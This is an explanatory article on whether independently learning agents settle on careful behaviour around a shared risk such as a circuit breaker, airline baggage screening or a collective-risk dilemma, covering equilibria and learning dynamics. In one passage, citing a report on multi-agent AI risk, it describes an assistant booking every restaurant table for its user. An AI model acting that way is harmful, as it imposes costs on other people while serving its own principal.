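# Can independently learning agents come to act carefully around a shared risk without central enforcement?

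## What shared risk, careful behaviour and convergence mean

A shared risk is a danger to a system that several agents use, where the probability or size of the danger depends on what all of them do. An agent is anything that makes its own choices, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Game theorists and researchers in multi-agent learning ask whether such agents, each learning only from its own experience and reward, settle on careful behaviour when no authority forces them to. Economists and ecologists asked a similar question about pastures and fisheries long before anyone asked it about software.

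Processors that share a power supply are one example. A server chip can "sprint" by switching on extra cores and running them faster for a couple of minutes, which speeds up data-analysis jobs two to seven times and draws 1.8 times the power. In *Distributed Strategies for Computational Sprints*, Fan, Zahedi and Lee (2019) modelled a rack of such chips behind one circuit breaker, with a software agent on each chip deciding when to sprint. The breaker never trips while fewer than a quarter of the chips sprint, and always trips once more than three quarters do. In between, the chance of a trip grows with the number of sprinting chips. After a trip, batteries power the current sprints until they finish, and then no chip may sprint until the batteries have recharged, which takes eight to ten times as long as a sprint. Zahedi and Lee (2020) point out in *A Win for Game Theory in the Data Center*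 that this lockout applies even to users who did not sprint.

A careful act lowers the shared risk but requires the agent to give something up. On the rack, that means passing up a sprint. A careless act requires the agent to give up less but leaves the risk higher, as when a user sprints whenever the chip is cool. When Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who all sprinted at every chance, each user spent more than half the time locked out. Most papers use "cooperate" or "contribute" for the careful act and "defect" for the careless one.

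### Three structures of shared risk

Not every shared risk works like a circuit breaker, and a result about one structure does not carry over to another without an argument.

The collective-risk dilemma models situations in which a group must contribute enough to prevent a disaster, as when neighbours build a flood wall. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) uses a version in which every agent starts with the same endowment and contributes either a fixed amount or nothing. If too few agents contribute, then with probability *r* every agent in the group loses whatever it has left. If the number of contributors reaches a threshold, everyone keeps what they have left, and further contributions give no extra protection.

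In other cases, an accident starts with one agent and spreads to others. An unpatched computer, for example, can catch a virus and pass it over a trusted connection to machines that were patched against outside attack. Economists call this interdependent security, where an agent's own precautions are worth less when its neighbours take none. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, compare a new computer virus to a pandemic and suggest that these may be the only two domains with this exact structure. That seems too narrow, because their own example of a single mistake blacking out a smart grid run by many AI systems has much the same structure.

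Other systems degrade as careless acts accumulate. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, study a group that moves between a prosperous state and a degraded state in which joint effort yields less. In each round, the chance of falling into the degraded state equals the fraction of careless agents, so one careless member in a group of five creates a 20% chance. The group recovers only when every member is careful at the same time. The power supply is a more forgiving system of this type because its batteries recharge over time, so it can recover without every agent being careful.

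Overuse of a common-pool resource is a different problem from shared risk, although people often use one name for both. A common-pool resource is a stock, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin, that is hard to fence off and from which each unit one user takes is unavailable to everyone else. A sprint takes nothing from the other chips, but it raises the probability of a loss that falls on all of them together. Zahedi and Lee call sprinting a tragedy of the commons and compare it to an overgrazed pasture. The comparison holds for the incentives, since the gain is private and the damage is spread over the group. It fails for what the agents can observe, which is all that agents learning from experience have to go on. A herder can see the grass thinning gradually. An agent on a rack where a fifth of the chips sprint sees no bad consequence however long this continues, and then the same act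 becomes dangerous because others have started doing it.

### When carelessness pays

Suppose two chips share one breaker. In this invented example, each chip has a base payoff of 6 per period, and sprinting adds 4. A trip reduces each chip's payoff by 10 because the lockout lasts for several periods. The table shows chip A's expected payoff, and chip B's is the mirror image. The figure before the slash assumes a tolerant breaker, which trips 30% of the time when one chip sprints and 60% when both do, while the figure after it assumes a sensitive breaker, which trips 50% and 80% of the time.

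| | B holds back | B sprints |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6 / 6 | 3 / 1 |
| A sprints | 7 / 5 | 4 / 2 |

With the tolerant breaker, A does better by sprinting whatever B does. A gets 7 rather than 6 if B doesn't sprint, and 4 rather than 3 if B does. B faces the same choice, so both sprint and get 4 each, when they could have had 6 each by not sprinting. Mutual sprinting is the only equilibrium here, meaning the only set of behaviours in which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard term social dilemma for any situation in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good. This one, in which each agent does better by being careless whatever the other does, is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

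With the touchy breaker, A now does better by holding back if B holds back (6 against 5), but still does better by sprinting if B sprints (2 against 1). This gives the game two equilibria, one careful and one careless. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt. The hard part is reaching the careful equilibrium, since nobody needs to force agents to stay there once they have. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language-model agents, notes in its summary of earlier theory that the risk of collective failure can turn a trap in which everyone defects into this kind of coordination problem.

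A worse danger can make care harder to sustain, as it does in the power-supply model. Fan and colleagues found an equilibrium there in which agents sprint only when the gain is large, and a poor one in which everybody sprints because everybody else does. When they made recovery from a trip take forever, no equilibrium avoided tripping the breaker. If agents hold back enough to make the breaker safe, each one sees no risk and sprints a little more. This result differs from the table because the model has many more agents. One sprint raises the chance of a trip by 30 to 50 percentage points with two chips, but hardly at all with a thousand.

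### How an independent learner adjusts

Game theory usually assumes that agents can work out their best reply. An independent learner finds it by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour based on its own observations and rewards, with no shared controller or shared reward. The usual framework is reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that have led to higher rewards.

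Many such learners store a Q-value for each act in each situation, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking that act there and behaving well afterwards. The total counts later rewards for less. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the agent values reward one step later compared with reward now. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, give the standard update rule, known as Q-learning:

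$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the act, *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next situation, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose a chip's agent has γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and values a sprint at 60 and holding back at 59, ignoring the cooling-off after a sprint. It sprints and earns 10, but the breaker trips, and the best value it can expect from the lockout is 30. The experience is worth 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37, so the new estimate for sprinting is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 37 = 57.7, and holding back now looks better. Had the breaker held, the next situation would have been worth 60, the experience 64, and the new estimate 60.4. An agent with γ = 0 would have recorded a 10 either way. It cannot learn from the breaker tripping, because all the lost reward comes later.

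Exploration means trying acts other than the one that currently looks best. Without it, the agent in the example might never sprint again, and so never find out whether one unlucky trip had made sprinting look worse than it is. A common method is to take the best-looking act most of the time and pick at random otherwise. Around a shared risk, this means that an agent whose estimates favour care will still sometimes act carelessly. With two acts and a random pick one time in ten, it does so once in every twenty choices on average.

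Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning converges on the right values for a single learner in an unchanging environment with finitely many situations and actions, if the learning rate meets certain conditions. With several learners, the environment changes because each agent's improvement alters the results that the others get from their actions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* that the guarantees for single agents do not generally carry over, and that learning can oscillate or collapse.

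### What "converge on care" can mean

Claims that agents "learn to cooperate" run together several things that can come apart.

In the weakest sense of convergence, care is an equilibrium, so no agent would gain by becoming careless alone. This condition concerns only payoffs and doesn't explain how agents would reach the equilibrium.

A stronger claim is that care is stable under learning, meaning that if the agents' estimates are disturbed slightly, further learning brings them back. Agents can also appear careful for a while even when the game has no careful equilibrium. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues examined a one-shot game whose only equilibrium is mutual defection, yet learners that started with optimistic estimates and explored little settled into cooperating more often than not. They attributed this to biased estimates that the learners explored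 too little to correct, and the effect disappeared once exploration passed a threshold. Good behaviour in a simulation is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that behaving well benefits the agents.

The outcome also depends on how the agents behave at the start. The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting behaviours from which learning ends there. With the touchy breaker in the table, A does better by holding back only if B holds back more than half the time. Two agents that begin mostly careless will therefore tend to stay careless, even though a stable careful equilibrium exists. The learning method can move the boundary between basins. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played in a changing environment, the exploration paper by Geng and colleagues reports that a moderate amount of exploration removed the careless resting point. What counts as a typical starting point is partly the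 researcher's choice, and papers differ on it.

The most demanding claim is that agents remain careful despite newcomers and shocks. Du and colleagues list cooperation with unfamiliar partners among the field's open challenges, because an agent must reciprocate with well-meaning strangers while resisting those who would exploit it. Biologists similarly test whether a population can resist invasion by a few individuals that behave differently. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, the chips quickly returned to their equilibrium rate of sprinting after an emergency, but they were following strategies worked out in advance, which is easier than relearning them.

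### Who enforces, and who designs

A system "without central enforcement" can still include other kinds of enforcement. Where there is none at all, agents face only the natural consequences of what they do, such as the breaker's lockout, which affects careful and careless agents alike. Under peer sanctions, agents penalise or exclude one another, or withdraw their cooperation. A local body, such as a users' association for one irrigation canal, has authority over its own members and its own stretch of the system. Central enforcement means detection and penalties by an authority that stands outside the group and binds all of it. Fan and colleagues describe how this would work on the rack. A coordinator would monitor the sprints and permanently ban any agent that broke its assigned strategy from sprinting. In theory, the threat of a ban would be enough to keep agents to their strategies.

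The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that self-interested users of an open commons will ruin it, because each gets the full gain from using more but bears only a fraction of the damage. He thought appeals to conscience were useless and the only remedy was coercion agreed on by those subject to it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, by contrast, spent decades documenting fisheries and irrigation systems whose users wrote their own rules, watched one another and punished breaches, lightly at first. She did not think this happened by itself. In her laboratory experiments, isolated, anonymous people over-harvested, much as pessimists had predicted. Agents that cannot talk or recognise one another are more like those subjects than like the irrigators, so her optimism does not automatically apply to them.

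Hammond and colleagues classify such cases as conflict, one of the risks of advanced AI. They use the word broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly opposed goals where some agent could be better off without making another worse off. This includes a depleted fishery, as well as two sprinting chips that earn 4 each when both could earn 6. They are concerned because AI can remove the practical, legal and social obstacles that keep selfish behaviour in check. In their low-stakes example, an assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Making each agent serve its own user faithfully does not help, because the users' interests diverge.

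The same report warns that a fix will probably fail if it needs all agents to run one learning algorithm, or rewrites their objectives, when private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently. Many results on "decentralised" agents depend on hidden central coordination of this sort. On Fan and colleagues' rack, no one polices the sprints, but a coordinator collects a performance profile from every agent, computes the equilibrium and gives each agent its strategy. The result, up to 6.8 times the throughput of indiscriminate sprinting, shows that agents will keep to a good equilibrium once the coordinator has found it for them, but not that they would find it by trial and error.

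A reward can also act as a hidden form of central control. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on a collective objective, which no group of independently built agents would share. Even this objective did not ensure careful behaviour. In games where players choose how much to give to a common pot, the model's average contribution fell from 81% of its endowment at one point in training to 31% soon after, and later recovered only to about half the endowment. When players could punish one another, the average contribution stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

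## Equilibrium analysis: when care pays a self-interested agent

A useful benchmark for learning agents is what an agent would choose if it already knew the rules, the odds and what everyone else would do. If taking care doesn't leave that agent better off, a learner that estimates its own rewards correctly has no reason to end up careful either. Two games are simple enough to solve by hand: the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must reach a target, and interdependent security, in which one agent's accident can spread to another.

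### A group with a target to meet

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* uses a version of the collective-risk dilemma in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what the others gave. The target is 120, so an equal split means each player gives 20. If the pool reaches the target, players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, a single lottery for the whole group decides whether they all lose those units, which happens with probability *r*.

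Only the totals matter for the payoffs. Write $x_i$ for what player *i* gives over the whole game and *X* for the pool. The player's expected payoff is

$$u_i = \begin{cases} 40 - x_i & \text{if } X \ge 120 \\ (1-r)(40 - x_i) & \text{if } X < 120 \end{cases}$$

To find the equilibria, take each possible size of the pool and ask whether any player could gain by changing its own total. (Assume that *r* is below 1. If a missed target means certain ruin, players who miss it end with nothing whatever they gave, and many failing outcomes become equilibria by default.)

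If the pool is short of 120, anyone who gave would have done better to give nothing, since the group misses the target either way. The only equilibrium that misses the target is therefore the one in which nobody gives. It exists at every level of risk, because a player who gives alone can raise the pool to 40 at most.

Players give in even amounts, so a pool above 120 is at least 122. Some contributor could then give 2 less and the pool would still reach the target, so a pool above 120 is never an equilibrium.

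The remaining case is a pool of exactly 120, where no player gains by giving more. A player who gives less makes the group miss the target, so the best such deviation is to give nothing, for an expected payoff of 40(1 − *r*). Continuing to give $x_i$ yields 40 − $x_i$, which is at least as good if $x_i$ ≤ 40*r*. Six contributions of at most 40*r* can add up to 120 only if 240*r* is at least 120, so an equilibrium that meets the target exists only when the risk is at least one half.

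At a risk of exactly one half, nobody will give more than 20, so only the equal split works. A higher risk allows unequal splits. At *r* = 0.9 a player will give up to 36, so four players can give 30 each while two give nothing. Each of the four keeps 10, and would expect only 4 if it stopped giving. The two free riders keep 40. A careful equilibrium can therefore be very unfair, and the analysis gives no reason to expect the fair one instead.

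Meeting the target also becomes worthwhile for the group at a risk of one half. If the players split the target equally, each keeps 20 for certain, whereas if nobody gives, each keeps 40(1 − *r*) on average, which is 36 at a risk of 0.1 and 4 at a risk of 0.9. Below one half, a group in which nobody gives does better on average than one that meets the target, so its giving nothing should not be counted as a failure.

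If nobody randomises, letting players react to one another over the ten rounds doesn't change the totals that can occur in equilibrium. Any player can secure at least 40(1 − *r*) by never giving, and players can reach any of the splits above by following fixed schedules. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* leaves open whether players would keep to these schedules after one of them skipped a round, since the others may then do better by making up the shortfall.

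The cut-off at one half assumes that agents care only about their average payoff. An agent that dislikes gambling will pay for safety at a lower risk. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its money, it prefers a certain 20 to a 70% chance of 40 (4.47 against 4.43), so a risk of 0.3 is enough to make giving worthwhile. A self-interested agent has no reason to give when *r* is zero or once the pool has reached 120, whatever its attitude to risk. The benchmark is not a prediction of actual play, and most of the language models in the study gave about 20 at every risk above zero.

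### Earning more than the others

Within a group, whoever gives less earns more. Players in the same group share one pool and one lottery, so their payoffs differ only by what each gave. If the group meets the target, a player who gave 10 ends up with 10 more than a player who gave 20. If the group misses it, the gap is 10 only when the savings survive, so it averages 10(1 − *r*).

A player that gives less can earn more than the rest of its group and still be worse off than if it had given its full share. Suppose six players would each give 20 at a risk of 0.9, and one of them cuts its total to 18. The pool ends at 118, which misses the target. The other five players' expected payoffs drop from 20 to 2, and that of the player who gave less drops from 20 to 2.2, a loss of almost nine tenths.

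An agent's response to the cut therefore depends heavily on what it compares its reward with. An agent that looks at its own earlier results will regret the cut, while one that copies its most successful neighbour will copy the cut too. Equilibrium analysis assumes that each agent compares its own options and ignores how its neighbours are doing.

### When one contribution makes the difference

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, studied a large population whose members copy others from across the whole population. Members meet in random groups of *N* to play the all-or-nothing form of the dilemma, in which a contribution costs a fraction *c* of the endowment and a group needs at least *M* contributors.

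A contribution changes the outcome only when exactly *M* − 1 of the other members contribute. With fewer, the group misses the target anyway, and with more, it gets there anyway. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, whose own interest is in agents that don't know the threshold, state the resulting condition compactly. Contributing pays only if the risk, multiplied by the chance of being the member who makes the difference, exceeds the cost. When a fraction *x* of the population contributes, the condition is

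$$r \binom{N-1}{M-1} x^{M-1}(1-x)^{N-M} > c$$

In a group of six that needs three contributors, each giving a tenth of their endowment, one member's contribution is most likely to decide whether the group succeeds when 40% of the population contributes. The chance is then about 35%, so contributing pays only if the risk exceeds 0.1/0.35, or about 0.29. Below that level, careless members always do better, and contributors die out however many there were at the start.

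At higher risk, contributing pays when the share of contributors in the population is within a middle band, which runs from 20% to 63% when *r* is 0.5 and from 12% to 74% when *r* is 1. If the share starts below the band, one more contributor rarely makes a difference, and contributors die out. If it starts inside the band, it grows until it reaches the top. Above the band, most groups have more contributors than they need, so some members stop contributing and the share falls back. Higher risk therefore changes the problem from one where not contributing always pays more to a coordination problem, where contributing spreads only if enough of the population already contributes.

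This game resembles the stag hunt of the sensitive circuit breaker, but its good outcome includes permanent free riders, whereas both chips hold back in the circuit breaker's careful equilibrium. At *r* = 1, about a quarter of the population never gives, yet roughly 95% of the groups are safe.

The one-shot game has careful equilibria even without imitation. If exactly *M* − 1 others are going to contribute, a rational player contributes too whenever *r* is greater than *c*. Santos and Pacheco introduce their model by saying that rational players facing the dilemma once would defect, because defectors always earn more in mixed groups. As in the previous section, this confuses earning more than one's neighbours with choosing better.

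Small groups make coordination easier. If half the members must contribute and a contribution again costs a tenth of the endowment, the condition above gives these minimum risks:

| Group size | Contributors needed | Lowest risk at which contributing can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 24 | 0.86 |

Somewhere past sixty members, even certain ruin is not enough to make contributing worthwhile, because each member is so unlikely to make the difference. Group size matters less if the number of contributors needed stays at two, since the minimum risk needed then never rises above about 0.27. A large group also needs a smaller share of contributors for cooperation to get started, but it settles at a smaller share too.

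Santos and Pacheco conclude from results like these that many local agreements may protect the climate better than one world summit. This inference is weak for a single shared system, because in their model each group has its own target and suffers its own loss, so a small group that meets its target is safe. Dividing a thousand chips that share a circuit breaker into small groups would not give each group its own breaker. Their result on uneven groups carries over more easily, since it only requires that agents belong to different numbers of groups. When a few well-connected members took part in many groups, the stable share of contributors rose and the starting share needed to reach it fell slightly.

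### When accidents spread

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses airline baggage as its main case. An airline can pay to screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport. Pan Am could not have prevented the bombing by screening only the bags it checked in itself.

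Suppose there are two airlines, A and B. Protection costs *c* and completely removes the danger from an airline's own bags. An unprotected airline has a probability *p* of losing *L* to one of its own bags, and it exposes the other airline to a probability *q* of the same loss. A plane can blow up only once, so B's bags endanger an unprotected A only if A's own bags have not already destroyed the plane. With an initial income of *Y*, A's expected payoffs are as follows. The number in each cell is A's expected cost when *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 185.

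| | B protects itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A protects itself | *Y* − *c* (185) | *Y* − *c* − *qL* (285) |
| A does not | *Y* − *pL* (200) | *Y* − *pL* − (1 − *p*)*qL* (280) |

If B protects itself, A should do so whenever *c* is below *pL*, which is 200 here. If B does not, A should protect itself only if *c* + *qL* is less than *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, which simplifies to *c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, or 180. The limit is lower because in one case out of ten B's bag would destroy the plane even if A had protected itself, so A's protection is worth only nine tenths of 200.

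A cost of 185 falls between the two limits. A protects itself if B does (185 against 200) and not otherwise (285 against 280), and B reasons the same way. Both airlines protecting themselves is an equilibrium, and so is neither doing so, although the careless equilibrium costs each of them 95 more. Other costs give different games:

| Cost of protection | What informed agents do |
|---|---|
| Below 180 | Both protect themselves, whatever the other does |
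| 180 to 200 | Either both protect themselves or neither does |
| 200 to 280 | Neither does, though both would gain if both did |
| Above 280 | Neither does, and protection is not worth its price even for both together |

Between 200 and 280 the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither trust nor good information puts care in an agent's self-interest. The collective-risk dilemma has no such range when players can choose how much to give, because an equilibrium that meets the target appears at exactly the risk at which meeting it becomes worthwhile.

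Kunreuther and Heal prove that identical agents in the baggage game, however many there are, must all make the same choice in equilibrium, because each agent's protection makes protection more worthwhile for the others. Vaccination against a disease that spreads only from person to person becomes less worthwhile as others get vaccinated. If everyone else is vaccinated, a person has nobody to catch the disease from and no reason to get vaccinated, so in equilibrium some people get vaccinated and others don't. In the collective-risk dilemma, each contribution gives others more reason to contribute while the group is short of its target, but further contributions are unnecessary once the group has enough.

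When agents have different costs, some can choose to protect themselves while others don't. If protection costs one airline 210 and the other 170, the second protects itself and the first does not, each regardless of what the other does. Heal and Kunreuther (2003) analyzed this more general case in *You Only Die Once*, where the number of possible equilibria grows exponentially with the number of agents.

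### How unprotected agents weaken the incentive

Baggage is a mild example, because a bomb destroys one plane. A computer virus can go on to infect every machine on the network. If *n* − 1 other computers are unprotected, a protected one escapes infection from all of them with probability (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times. Protection is worth *pL* only in the cases where it escapes, so its value is

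$$pL(1-q)^{n-1}$$

With the same numbers as before, the value of protection to one computer when none of the others has any falls quickly:

| Computers on the network | Value of protecting one of them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 180 |
| 3 | 162 |
| 5 | 131 |
| 10 | 77 |
| 20 | 27 |
| 50 | 1 |

As the network grows without limit, the value goes to zero. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that in such a network, protection would have to be free for an agent to buy it regardless of what the others do.

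The careful equilibrium still exists in larger networks, though. If all the other computers have protection, protecting the last one is still worth 200 to its owner, whatever the network's size. But as the network grows, carelessness is also an equilibrium over a wider range of costs: from 180 upwards with two computers, 77 with ten, and almost nothing with fifty. Suppose protection costs 100. An owner will buy it if at most six other machines are unprotected. On a network of seven computers that condition always holds, so everyone buys protection without needing to coordinate. On a network of fifty, an owner buys it only if at least 43 of the other 49 have done so.

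Adding agents weakens the incentive to take care in some systems but not in all. When unprotected airlines spread their transferred bags among the others, each new airline adds a possible source of dangerous bags but also another place for them to go. The most an airline will pay to screen its bags when no other airline does so rises slightly, from 180 with two airlines to 180.9 with ten. Fire in a block of flats lies between the two cases. A serious fire usually damages only nearby floors, so a sprinkler is worth less when more of the flats close by are unprotected, whatever the size of the building. The effect of adding agents depends on how many of them a single failure can reach, which depends partly on the system's design.

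A similar weakening occurs when careless acts raise one shared probability of failure, with no contagion between agents. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which each careless member multiplies the group's chance of survival by the same factor. If that factor is 0.8, the first careless member adds 20 percentage points to the risk of failure, the second adds 16 and the tenth adds fewer than 3. When many others are careless, an agent therefore reduces the risk only slightly by being careful, and so gains little from it.

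### Which equilibrium, and by what process

Both games can have a careful and a careless equilibrium at the same time, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the agents reach. Kunreuther and Heal call the solution of their two-airline game "indeterminate" when both equilibria exist. For the general problem, Heal and Kunreuther write that it is "not clear which equilibria will emerge", although a change by one well-placed agent can sometimes lead the others to change too.

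An agent's guess about what the others will do can fill part of the gap. If protection costs 185, airline A gains 15 by protecting itself when B does too, and loses 5 when B does not. A should therefore expect to gain from protection if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to protect itself. At a cost of 195, the gain is 5 and the loss is 15, so the threshold rises to 75%. Both costs produce the same pair of equilibria, but care is far easier to reach at the lower cost. Equilibrium analysis can supply these thresholds, but it does not explain how A forms its guess.

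Games also differ in how far apart their equilibria are. In the six-player dilemma at a risk of 0.9, no player will accept giving more than 36, so at least four players must change together to get from universal carelessness to an equilibrium that meets the target. A player who tries giving 20 alone cuts its expected payoff from 4 to 2. For agents that learn one at a time by trial and error, this is a much worse starting point than in the two-airline game, where an airline that tries protection alone at a price of 185 loses only 5.

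Making care more effective does not necessarily get agents to start taking care. In Li and colleagues' game, some members pay extra for a shield that protects everyone, but only once enough of them have joined. Where universal carelessness is stable, a stronger shield does nothing for the first few who pay, because they are too few to activate it. For some settings the game has three stable outcomes, and the initial mix of members determines which one the group reaches. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) models a risk and a cost of contributing that both rise as contributors become scarcer. The worst state, with no contributors and the highest risk and cost, was stable for every setting of the model. Some settings also had better stable states, and the starting levels of cooperation, risk and cost then determined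 where the population ended up.

Even the starting point doesn't always determine the outcome. In Santos and Pacheco's very large population, a share of contributors below the lower edge of the band always shrinks to zero. They also simulated a population of 50 with the same payoffs, but with occasional copying errors and random changes of behaviour. When the risk was high, chance pushed the share of contributors above that edge, and contributors were in the majority most of the time, wherever the population began. The small population differed mainly in how its members adjusted their behaviour, since the equilibrium conditions were nearly the same. Its members still relied on seeing what others earned and copying the successful ones, which an independent learner cannot do because it observes only its own rewards.

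## Mathematics of learning: when learned care is stable

The rewards that independent learners receive depend partly on luck, and one agent's bad luck changes how it behaves, which changes what the others learn. These effects are too complicated to work out by hand, so researchers average over the luck and study the typical course of learning.

### Turning learners into equations

Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, worked out how to do this for agents whose environment moves between several states. Their agents interact infinitely many times before changing their behaviour, so good and bad luck cancel out. For each act in each state, the average gap between the value an agent expected and the value it found is then a fixed number that follows from the rules of the game and everyone's current behaviour.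 The agents use these averages to adjust their behaviour, and the process repeats. Real learners adjust after far fewer interactions. Sawicki, Berner and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems*, describe the idealised agents as learning as if they had a perfect model of their environment and of one another's current behaviour.

Geng and colleagues use a continuous-time version in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. One of the learners they study, called actor-critic, keeps two records: an estimate of what each act is worth in each state, and the probability of choosing each act. The estimates adjust much faster than the probabilities. By the time an agent's behaviour has shifted noticeably, its estimates have caught up with what each act is really worth, given how everyone now behaves. If $x_a$ is the probability of choosing act *a* in some state and $Q_a$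 is the value of that act, behaviour changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_a}{dt} = \eta\, x_a\,(Q_a - \bar{Q})$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the average value of the agent's current mix of acts and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose an agent is careful half the time, and care is worth 10 and carelessness 8. Its average is 9, so it becomes careful more often, and the change slows down as carelessness dies out. Biologists use an equation of the same form, the replicator equation, to describe how a type that reproduces faster than average spreads through a population. In the learning version the competing types are the acts open to one agent, which therefore doesn't need to see what anyone else earns.

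Behaviour stops changing when every act the agent still uses is worth the same, but that alone does not make the behaviour stable. An agent that is never careless would stay that way even if carelessness were the better act, though only until it tried carelessness once. Geng and colleagues prove that a rule prescribing one act for each state is stable under learning if, when everyone follows it, the prescribed act is strictly the best one for every agent in every state. This stricter test works for actor-critic learners and, when exploration is rare, for the Q-learners described earlier.

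This turns a question about learning into one about payoffs, namely whether an agent can gain from one careless act if everyone is careful afterwards. The answer shows where learning can settle, but doesn't show that it will. When Barfuss, Donges and Kurths ran their equations on two games, each with two agents and two states, learning settled down under some settings but cycled forever or moved chaotically under others.

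### The price of one careless act

Geng and colleagues' simplest changing environment has two agents and two states, one prosperous and one degraded. A careful act lowers the agent's own payoff by *c* and raises the other agent's by $b_A$ in the prosperous state, or by a smaller $b_B$ in the degraded state. Whatever the current state, the next period is prosperous if both agents are careful and degraded otherwise.

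In one of their simulations, care costs 1 and the benefits are 5 and 2. The table shows what an agent earns from a prosperous start if the other agent is always careful.

| | This period | Next period | Each period after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful throughout | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Careless once, then careful | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The careless act saves 1 now and costs 3 in the next period. An agent with discount factor γ counts that later loss as 3γ, so care is better if γ is above one third. In general, the careless act saves *c* and replaces one prosperous period with a degraded one, so care is stable when

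$$\gamma\,(b_A - b_B) > c$$

The same condition applies if the system is already degraded. A careful act helps restore prosperity in the next period, and a careless act delays recovery by one period, so the saving and the loss are the same as before.

The other agent stays careful and doesn't punish the careless act, so the loss comes entirely from the degraded environment. But in repeated games where the environment doesn't change, an agent that is careful whatever happens gives its partner no reason to be careful, and Geng and colleagues find that unconditional care is never stable.

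Two other rules can be stable in the changing environment. The first is for both agents to be careless in both states. Neither gains by changing alone, because the next period will be degraded anyway. With rare exploration, this equilibrium exists at every discount factor. The second is for both agents to be careful until the system degrades and careless from then on. This requires only γ > *c*/$b_A$, or 0.2 with the numbers above, because under this rule a single careless act ends the prosperous state for good. In the simulations, where agents valued the future almost as much as the present (γ = 0.999), those that started out careless consistently learned to be careful in both states. They escaped the careless equilibrium because of random variation in their experience, which the averaged equations leave out.

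### When care pays whatever the others do

In Geng and colleagues' game, carelessness remains stable however patient the agents are, because a lone careful agent achieves nothing. With many real dangers, though, even one careful agent lowers the odds of disaster. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues study a game of this kind, with climate change in mind, in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020). According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the actors stand for cities, states or unions of states, and a careful act might be cutting emissions.

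*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-agent version. Each careless agent adds a fixed amount to the chance that the system collapses. After a collapse, both agents take a loss in every period until the system recovers, which happens with a fixed probability per period.

Some invented payoffs show how this changes the incentives. Being careful lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3, so while the system is prosperous, each earns 2 if both are careful and 0 if both are careless. Each careless agent adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse in the next period. Each period that the system is collapsed, each agent loses *m* and the system has a chance *p* of recovering.

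Carelessness always saves 1, so care pays when 0.1γ*G* is greater than 1. Here *G* is how much better off an agent is in the prosperous state than in the collapsed one, counting all later periods. Its size depends on how the agents behave:

$$G_{\text{both careful}} = \frac{2+m}{1-\gamma(1-p)}, \qquad G_{\text{both careless}} = \frac{m}{1-\gamma(0.8-p)}$$

Careless agents have less to protect, because they earn nothing in the prosperous state and soon lose it. When *m* = 5, *p* = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, mutual care and mutual carelessness are both stable. If both agents are careful, *G* is 18.9, and a careless act reduces expected later payoffs by 1.32, more than the 1 it gains. If both are careless, *G* is only 9.8 and the reduction is 0.69, so neither agent gains by becoming careful.

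The next table gives the discount factors at which the incentives change.

| Loss per period after collapse | Chance of recovery per period | Care is stable if γ is above | Carelessness is no longer stable if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.83 | never |
| 1 | 0.3 | never | never |

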